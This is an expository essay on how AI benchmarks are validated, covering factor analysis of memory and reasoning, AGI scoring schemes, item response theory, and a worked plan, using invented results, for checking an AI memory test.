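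Perhaps a single ability lies behind all four tests. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and any two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings. If the loadings are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the word list and the story correlate at *ab*, and the puzzles and the series at *cd*. Multiplying these two correlations gives *abcd*, and so does pairing the tests in either of the other possible ways:

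- list with story, puzzles with series: .48 × .63 = .302
- list with puzzles, story with series: .36 × .21 = .076
- list with series, story with puzzles: .28 × .27 = .076

The three products should be equal, but one is four times as large as the others, so a single factor can't explain the table.

Two factors can account for the correlations. If memory and reasoning are separate but correlate at φ, a memory test and a reasoning test should correlate at the product of their loadings and φ. Each of the smaller products multiplies two such correlations, so it equals the larger product times φ². φ² is therefore .0756 / .3024, or .25, and φ is .50. Loadings of .8 for the list, .6 for the story, .9 for the puzzles and .7 for the series then reproduce every correlation. For example, the list and the puzzles should correlate at .8 × .5 × .9 = .36.

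Real tables never fit this neatly. A program searches for the loadings that fit the table most closely, and the researcher decides how many factors to allow, whether the remaining mismatch is acceptable, and what to name the factors. The factor shared by the puzzles and the series might be reasoning, but it might also be practice with abstract puzzles. The analysis can find only what the tests contain, so a set of tests without any memory tests can't produce a memory factor.

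### Working memory and reasoning in people

In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990), Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal reported testing reasoning and working memory in four groups of US Air Force recruits, more than 2,000 people in all. The reasoning and working-memory factors correlated between .80 and .90. They still differed somewhat: reasoning correlated more strongly with general knowledge, and working memory with processing speed.

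Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle combined 86 samples in 2005 and found a much lower average correlation between working memory and general intelligence, only .48 even after they corrected for unreliability. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway replied with 14 data sets from over 3,100 young adults, in which the median correlation between working memory and reasoning factors was .72. By these estimates, the two abilities share about 23% (.48²) or 52% (.72²) of their variation. Both groups agreed that working memory and reasoning aren't the same ability.

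The estimates differ mainly because Ackerman's group averaged correlations between tests, while Kane's group used correlations between factors. In the invented table, the four correlations between a memory test and a reasoning test average .28, while the correlation between the factors is .50. If every test had a reliability of .85, Spearman's correction would raise the .28 only to .33, because it removes only random error. A factor also leaves out whatever is specific to one test, as it did for Schmiedek and colleagues' n-back and span tasks.

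The choice of tests also affects the correlation. Ackerman's group looked at general intelligence, which is broader than the reasoning that Kane's group studied. Some of Kyllonen and Christal's memory tests also required reasoning. In one, recruits saw short equations one at a time, such as A = B + 2 and then B = 5, and had to work out the value of each letter. A test like that would correlate with reasoning even if holding information in mind were unrelated to reasoning. The .72 is probably the best of the three estimates for deciding whether the abilities are the same, but anyone predicting reasoning from a single memory test should expect a much lower correlation.

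### Scoring AI models on human abilities

Factor analysis also produced the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme of mental abilities, named in part for Raymond Cattell, not the James McKeen Cattell who tested Columbia's freshmen. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises Kevin McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, short-term memory, and long-term storage and retrieval are separate broad abilities in it.

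*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the scheme to score AI models. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows the four abilities that concern memory and reasoning.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
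| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| All ten abilities | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained seven points in reasoning and none in either kind of long-term memory, so the scores didn't rise together, but two models are far too few for a factor analysis.

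The working memory score is a poor measure of how much a model can keep track of. Both models earned full marks for text, and GPT-5 lost six points, all on sounds, images and combinations of the two. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe the models' working memory for text as comparable with people's, if not far superior. But text tasks such as sorting nonsense words have the same weakness as n-back, because the words stay in view.

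The zero for storage depends on what counts as part of the model. A model's weights don't change after training, so they will never contain what a user mentioned this morning. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and outside search as workarounds that hide this weakness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival scheme from Google DeepMind, also with ten abilities. It would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so an assistant with a good memory system could earn points for storage without any change to its weights. Burnell and colleagues accept that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

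McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but the two were quite different in these two models. Both models could fluently retrieve what they had learned in training, though they often made things up, and neither could store new information long-term.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that validating a test on people can't show that it measures the same property in a machine. The spatial working memory test in Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) is an example. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged .90 out of 1 from memory, and .98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, so they didn't have to remember anything, yet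 several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to hold the information and models struggle to manipulate it. That may be true of some models, but GPT-5's low score probably came from misreading the pictures. Its score rose from .63 to .99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained nothing new, so GPT-5 could evidently use the information once it could read it.

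The total score can hide all of this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and 0% for storage would still earn nine points for speed, even though it couldn't retain anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise low scores more heavily. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8%, but the paper gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, as 1.9%. (A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the 1.9% presumably comes from replacing the zero with a tiny number.) Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the separate scores along with the total.

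The 57% is also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better when run as an agent, especially on memory. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that nobody has directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

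### A general factor among models

Researchers can also run the factor analysis on AI models' scores, without assuming that models have the same abilities as people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early attempts. In 2023 Burnell and a different group of colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) then tried to fit abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme to the scores of 591 models, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. Instead, they found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and that the average correlation between tests was .73.

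Haznitrama and colleagues also report a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These results could mean that models have one broad ability instead of separate ones for memory and reasoning. But Ilić and Gignac's scores came mostly from a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, so a separate memory factor had little chance of appearing. A simpler explanation for the scores rising together is that larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

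### Comparing models of the same size

A model's size is usually the number of its weights. Suppose that, across a set of models, memory and reasoning scores correlate .80 with each other, and .85 and .90 with size. If size were the only reason that the two scores went together, they would correlate .85 × .90, or .765. The partial correlation measures what is left when size is held fixed:

(.80 − .85 × .90) / √((1 − .85²)(1 − .90²)) = .035 / .230 = .15

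The numerator is the part of the correlation that model size doesn't explain, and the denominator rescales it to the variation that remains among models of the same size. Most of the .80 correlation came from comparing large models with small ones, so it is weaker evidence of a single ability than it seems.

The partial correlation of .15 is, however, sensitive to small changes in the original correlation between memory and reasoning. It would fall to .02 if the original correlation were .77 and rise to .28 if it were .83. Measurement error in the tests also affects it. If the memory test had a reliability of .80, Spearman's correction would raise the test's correlations to about .89 with reasoning and .95 with size, and the partial correlation would become .29.

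Size may also be part of the reason memory and reasoning are related. Developers make models larger to improve them, and a larger model might reason better partly because it can keep track of more. Holding size fixed would then remove some of the real connection between memory and reasoning. A low partial correlation shows that the original correlation of .80 was poor evidence for a shared ability, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated.

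Kearns measured how model size, counted in weights, affected the real scores of 4,395 public models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets from .64 to .48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The number of weights doesn't capture differences in the amount and quality of training text, which may explain some of the rest.

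Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", a factor analysis in which an AI model's size helps to determine its abilities. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was a proxy for size.

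The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the structured model both added size and replaced the usual straight lines with S-shaped curves. It used curves because scores flatten out near the level of guessing and near 100%. When Kearns used the curves without size, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model, so the curves rather than size seem to have broken up the dominant factor. The structured model also predicted scores on left-out puzzle sets slightly better than a rival method did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

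None of the three factors is clearly either memory or reasoning. The third depends most on puzzles about sequences of events and about objects that people keep swapping. Kearns describes solving these puzzles as reasoning over several steps and keeping track of a changing situation, but many psychologists would call keeping track of a changing situation working memory.

### Models with common ancestors

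Factor analysis normally treats test-takers as independent of one another, an assumption that AI models violate much more than schoolchildren do. Many public models are modified copies of the same few originals, and most were trained on much the same text. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

Suppose a study has 100 models in ten families of ten, and 90% of the variation in scores lies between families. The standard formula for the effective number of independent models is

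100 / (1 + (10 − 1) × .9) = 11

With 100 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of .15 would run from about −.05 to .34. With 11, it would run from about −.5 to .7, which is too wide to be useful. Adding more models from the same families would barely narrow it.

Shared training can also produce a common factor in memory and reasoning scores. If a developer adds both long conversations and mathematics problems to its training text, all the models in that family may improve on both kinds of test, even if neither ability helps the other. Contamination would have a similar effect if more of the benchmarks appeared in some families' training text than in others'.

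Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. This would narrow the range of scores and distort the correlations, as Columbia's entrance examinations did in Wissler's study. The set of models also changes so quickly that a factor found one year may not appear the next.

### What BenchMIRT found in individual questions

A factor analysis of total scores can't show which questions inside a benchmark depend on which ability. Item response theory can, because it fits a curve to each question. The curve gives the chance of a right answer, *P*, for a test-taker of ability θ:

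*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how steeply the curve rises. On a question with four options and a difficulty of 0, two test-takers with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 have a 53% and 72% chance of answering correctly if *a* is 1. If *a* is 4, their chances are 34% and 91%, so the question separates them much better. When there are several abilities, each question has a separate discrimination for each ability.

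*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, uses this method with several abilities. The researchers analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without telling the program what each benchmark was for. The program found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

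Most benchmarks matched their labels, but scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety tests, tracked reasoning scores much more closely. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The model has to avoid a stereotype about age, but also keep track of who did what and stick to the evidence. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant variance.

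On another benchmark, WMDP, models that reasoned better tended instead to get lower scores. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and in this set of tests a model scored well by refusing or failing to provide it. A reader who took the score as a simple measure of safety could think a model was withholding dangerous knowledge when it just didn't have any.

The BBQ finding is a correlation. Larger or newer models might do better on both BBQ and reasoning tests without one ability causing the other. A more direct check would be to keep the stereotype in each question, make the reasoning trivial, and see whether weaker models improved.

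The two dimensions are also less surprising given that six of the benchmarks tested general reasoning and the other ten came from a set of safety tests. None was chosen to test memory, so *BenchMIRT* can't show whether memory is separate from reasoning. Its method could still help answer that question, for example by showing which LoCoMo questions group with other memory tests and which group with reasoning tests.

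### From differences between models to processes inside one

Even a well-established factor describes differences *between* test-takers and needn't correspond to anything inside any one of them. Cars with higher top speeds tend to have stronger brakes, because expensive cars have better engines and better brakes. A factor analysis would produce a general factor of car quality, but no single part of a car corresponds to it, and fitting better brakes to a car doesn't make it faster.

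An ability can also exist in every model without producing a factor. If every model in a study earned full marks for working memory with text, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, those scores couldn't correlate with any others, even if the models relied heavily on working memory when reasoning.

Psychologists also have trouble telling whether memory and reasoning are separate abilities in people. If a person's reasoning were little more than working memory, training their working memory should improve their reasoning. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the training studies in 2016 and found no convincing improvement in reasoning compared with people who did some other kind of training. This is evidence against that idea, but it isn't decisive, because the training may have taught people the practice tasks without enlarging their working memory.

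Such experiments are easier with language models because researchers can change what a model remembers without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games come close to such an experiment. AGI Society notes that the higher score came from software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model's score on this reasoning test therefore probably depends heavily on memory.

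Memory alone isn't enough for reasoning, though. In Balesni and colleagues' two-hop experiments, models could recall each of two separately learned facts almost perfectly but never combined them without writing out the steps. A correlation across models would not show either result. It uses one reasoning score for each model, so the researcher would have to choose between 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

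## A worked plan for validating one AI memory test

Developers of AI benchmarks seldom check what their tests measure as thoroughly as a psychologist would. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

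These percentages are rough. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The 53.4% figure is a generous count because it includes articles that only suggested their design was closer to what users want.

Kane's method of writing out the whole argument, from the test answers to the conclusion, shows what a fuller check would involve. This example uses an invented test and invented results. The test has 200 questions, and its publisher says a high score shows that an assistant remembers what a user told it last month.

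### From 200 answers to a decision

The test has 20 fictional users, each with a month of conversations and ten questions. One user mentions early in the month that her sister is arriving on a Tuesday, and later asks which day her sister is arriving. All the facts are made up, so a model can't have learned them in training.

"Remembers" is too vague to test. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, MemBench, that separates factual memory from reflective memory, such as knowing a taste the user has never stated. This plan covers only factual memory. The claim is that when a user asks about something they said a month earlier, the assistant can usually answer, because its memory system kept the information. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what doesn't count. In this test, correctly guessing that a user's pet is a dog doesn't count as remembering it.

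Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four inferences Kane usually lists: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. But Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, point out that Kane offered them "as examples and not as a checklist". Language testers often add an explanation inference, from the score to the ability that is supposed to have produced it, and the memory test needs one too.

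| Inference | What it concludes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The assistant really got 78% right | The answer key or the judge is often wrong |
| Generalisation | It would do about as well on other questions of this kind | Scores change a lot with new users or new wording |
| Explanation | It did well because its memory system kept the facts | It does as well without them, or fails for other reasons |
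| Extrapolation | It will remember what real users say | Real users still have to repeat themselves |
| Decision | A buyer should choose it | Something cheaper works equally well |

The last column lists what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called rebuttals. In his example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless he has since become an American. A tester should write the rebuttals before collecting data. Cook and Hatala advise starting with the most doubtful assumption, which in this plan is the explanation, because an assistant can answer questions about the past in several ways.

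### What the four scores show

The tester runs the same model on the same questions under four conditions.

| What the model receives | Right answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 62 | 31 |
| The question and whatever the memory system retrieves | 156 | 78 |
| The question and the whole history | 160 | 80 |
| The question and only the relevant passages | 188 | 94 |

Some published tests already include such controls. For example, *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests models that read the history directly as well as models with memory systems.

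The model scores 31% without remembering anything and 94% when it is given the right passages, so a memory system could add up to 63 points. This one scores 78%, which adds 47 points, or about 75% of the possible gain. Anyone who saw only the 78% might credit the memory system with all of it, although the model could have answered many of those questions without it.

The missing 22 points also have more than one cause. Six of them come from 12 questions that the model gets wrong even when given the relevant passages, so the tester should check those questions for mistakes in the answer key. Better storage and retrieval could be expected to add at most the other 16 points.

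The memory system caused the 47-point gain, since nothing else changed. But the model gains 49 points by reading the whole history without a memory system, so the test provides no evidence that the memory system does anything plain reading couldn't.

If the memory system passes the model, say, 3,000 tokens from a history of 90,000, it is probably cheaper to run than giving the model the whole history. That may be a good reason to buy it, but the publisher's claim was about memory. To show that the system can do something the model can't do by reading the whole history, the test would need histories too long for the context window.

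*Learning to Remember* (2026) recommends a more direct check, in which the tester removes, corrupts, delays or replaces the memory's contents. Suppose the stored record says the sister arrives on Tuesday, and the tester changes it to Thursday. If the assistant now answers "Thursday", its answer depends on that record. The tester could also give the assistant another user's records, which should lower the score to 31% or less. If the score stayed near 78%, the answers would have to come from somewhere else, such as old messages left in the prompt by mistake.

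All four scores depend on the judge. Answers given without the history tend to be vague, and LoCoMo's usual judge often accepted vague answers. If this judge accepted one in five wrong answers in the question-only condition, the true score there would be about 14% rather than 31%, because 14% plus a fifth of the remaining 86% is about 31%. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from each condition.

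### How far the scores could be off

With a sample of *n* questions and a proportion *p* answered correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 78% of 200 questions, that is 78 ± 5.7, or about 72% to 84%.

Comparing two conditions takes more care because they use the same questions. The comparison depends on how many questions the model gets right in one condition but not in the other. Suppose it gets 18 right only with the memory system and 22 right only with the whole history. The difference is 4 questions, or 2 points, and its 95% interval runs from 8 points in favour of the whole history to 4 points in favour of the memory system, so the tester can't tell which is better. If the model still got a fifth of the questions right in only one condition, the tester would need about 1,900 questions to measure the difference to within 2 points.

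These intervals are also too narrow, because the ten questions about each user aren't independent. If a memory system fails to save one long conversation, it may lose several answers at once. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list independent sampling among the standard conditions for generalising from a benchmark, along with a large enough sample and test data that played no part in building the model. If 20% of the variation in right and wrong answers lies between users, the formula for related models in the previous section gives

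200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × .2) = 71

effective questions, and the interval for the 78% widens to about 68% to 88%. With 40 users and five questions each, the effective number would be 111. New users therefore add more information than extra questions about the same ones.

### Whether the assistant understood the questions

Hu and Lewis rescored models' answers to the n-back task under a different rule and found that the models had misunderstood the task. The same method works here. Suppose the user says their sister will arrive on Tuesday, then later says she will arrive on Friday instead. If the question is which day the user *first* mentioned, the right answer is Tuesday, but an assistant that takes it as a question about the current plan will answer "Friday".

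Suppose 14 of the 44 wrong answers fit this pattern. The memory system may have replaced the old record with the new one, or the model may have misread the question. To find out which, the tester repeats those 14 questions with both passages in the prompt. If the model still answers "Friday", it has misread the question, and a better memory system wouldn't help.

In a short practice round, the user states a fact and asks about it in the next message. This catches problems more basic than forgetting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills that a task requires but isn't meant to measure on their own, and allowing retries if a strict answer format might be causing failures. The tester should also count refusals separately, because an assistant may remember a medical detail and decline to repeat it.

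### Two other tests and a prediction

For convergent evidence, the tester could score what the assistant does instead of what it says, as Mishra and Mishra do with agents. The tester could ask it to book a taxi for the day the sister arrives, then use a program to check the date on the booking. MemoryArena would be a worse choice. He et al. describe retrieval, reasoning and action in its tasks as "inherently coupled", so a low correlation with its scores would be hard to interpret.

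For discriminant evidence, the tester can use a test that gives the model the relevant passages, since this mostly measures reading. The tester gives all three tests to 24 assistants, made by pairing each of six models with each of four memory systems.

| Correlation of the memory test with | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a remembered fact | .70 | .41 to .86 |
| Answering from the relevant passages | .35 | −.06 to .66 |

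As hoped, the memory test correlates more strongly with the taxi task than with the reading test, even though it shares its questions and format only with the reading test. If its correlation with reading had been .80, the test would mostly be ranking assistants by how well they read. But the intervals for the two correlations overlap, and they should be wider, because the 24 assistants share only six models.

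The grid of six models and four memory systems can also test whether differences between memory systems persist across language models. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the evidence on this as limited. If one memory system comes first with all six models, its lead probably isn't due to its pairing with one particular model. If the top system varies by model, the publisher shouldn't attribute a score to the memory system alone.

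Applying the test scores to real users requires checking a prediction that could fail. For two months, 300 volunteers use the same model. Half, chosen at random, get the memory system that scored 78%, and the rest get one that scored 60%. The tester predicts in writing that the first group will less often have to repeat something they have already told the assistant. Someone who doesn't know which system each person has then counts the repetitions. If the groups don't differ, the test may still measure recall under questioning, but a buyer would have little reason to care about the score.

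A test can predict accurately and still be a poor basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often finds cancers that don't need treatment. Similarly, an accurate memory test could be a bad reason to buy a memory system if a month of conversation fits in the context window and the model reads it just as well.

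Freiesleben and Zezulka's version of Kane's method ends by narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. Based on these results, the publisher could say that the memory system lets this assistant answer far more direct questions about the previous month than it could without any history. The results don't show that the system remembers better than a model that rereads everything, or that it will work for several years.

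### The dispute over foundations

The plan follows Kane, but researchers disagree about whether his approach is right for AI. Freiesleben would start with a nomological network, an account of how memory should relate to reasoning, processing speed and other abilities. The researcher would set this out before anyone wrote the 200 questions, then write a separate benchmark for each narrow task and check whether the scores correlate as predicted. This is more practical for machines than for people, because one model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired or learning from them.

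When the predictions fail, Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, since their makers have only begun to validate them properly. That seems right for many benchmarks, but it could leave a bad network in place. Freiesleben recommends starting from the human network, in which people with better memories tend to reason better. But an assistant's memory system is separate software, and a developer can replace it without changing how the model reasons. If memory and reasoning scores turned out to be unrelated across such assistants, the network would be more likely to be wrong than the benchmarks.

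Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim concerns a construct or a criterion, their term for something a test can measure directly. For GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, a claim about answering multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry mainly needs good coverage of those subjects and evidence that the result holds in other settings. A claim about general reasoning needs much more. Similarly, "answers direct questions about last month" is close to a criterion, while "has a good memory" is a construct.

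The two positions are closer than they look. Salaudeen and colleagues also call for a nomological network when a claim involves a construct, and say that the lack of one for AI is holding evaluation back. Freiesleben expects Kane's approach to become more useful once researchers have better theories of what models can do. They differ mostly about what to do until then. Salaudeen and colleagues would use imperfect tests to support narrow claims, while Freiesleben would work out what broad claims mean.

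On the causal view, a test is valid only if the ability exists and produces the scores, so someone who holds this view would want to look inside the model. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but not behind anything as broad as reasoning.

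This objection is much weaker for the invented test. A memory system's records are files that anyone with access can read and edit, so changing Tuesday to Thursday is the kind of experiment the causal view requires. The edit doesn't show how the model turns the record into an answer, but the claim was only that the system kept the fact. For a test like this one, it is probably best to start with the claim, as Salaudeen and colleagues do, and get the main evidence by editing the memory. A network matters more if the publisher wants to call the score a measure of memory in general.

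### Rankings when the scores can't be trusted

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives a reason to keep using benchmarks even when their scores can't be taken at face value. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms but argues that benchmarks still helped the field advance because "model rankings replicate to a surprising degree", even though the scores themselves do not.

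His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built another collection, ImageNot, from messy web data, and made it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. They then trained the main models of that period on ImageNot from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

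Suppose three memory systems score 78%, 70% and 61% on the invented test, and 66%, 59% and 48% on a new version with different users. The 78% evidently wasn't the first system's general rate of remembering, but the three systems ranked in the same order on both versions, and a buyer choosing among them needs only that order.

Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over automatically to language models. Nobody outside the company knows what a model has trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes training every model further on the same practice material before testing it. For the memory test, the tester could give every developer the same practice conversations and then test with new users. Hardt also warns against combining many different tasks into one ranking, because adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones.

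A stable ranking also doesn't show what the test measures. If the memory test mostly measured reading, the models that read best would come first on every new version, and the ranking would still replicate. Campbell and Fiske would call that agreement between versions reliability rather than validity. Rankings of memory systems may also be less stable than rankings of image classifiers, since the leading system in Spencer's test lost its lead as the history grew longer.
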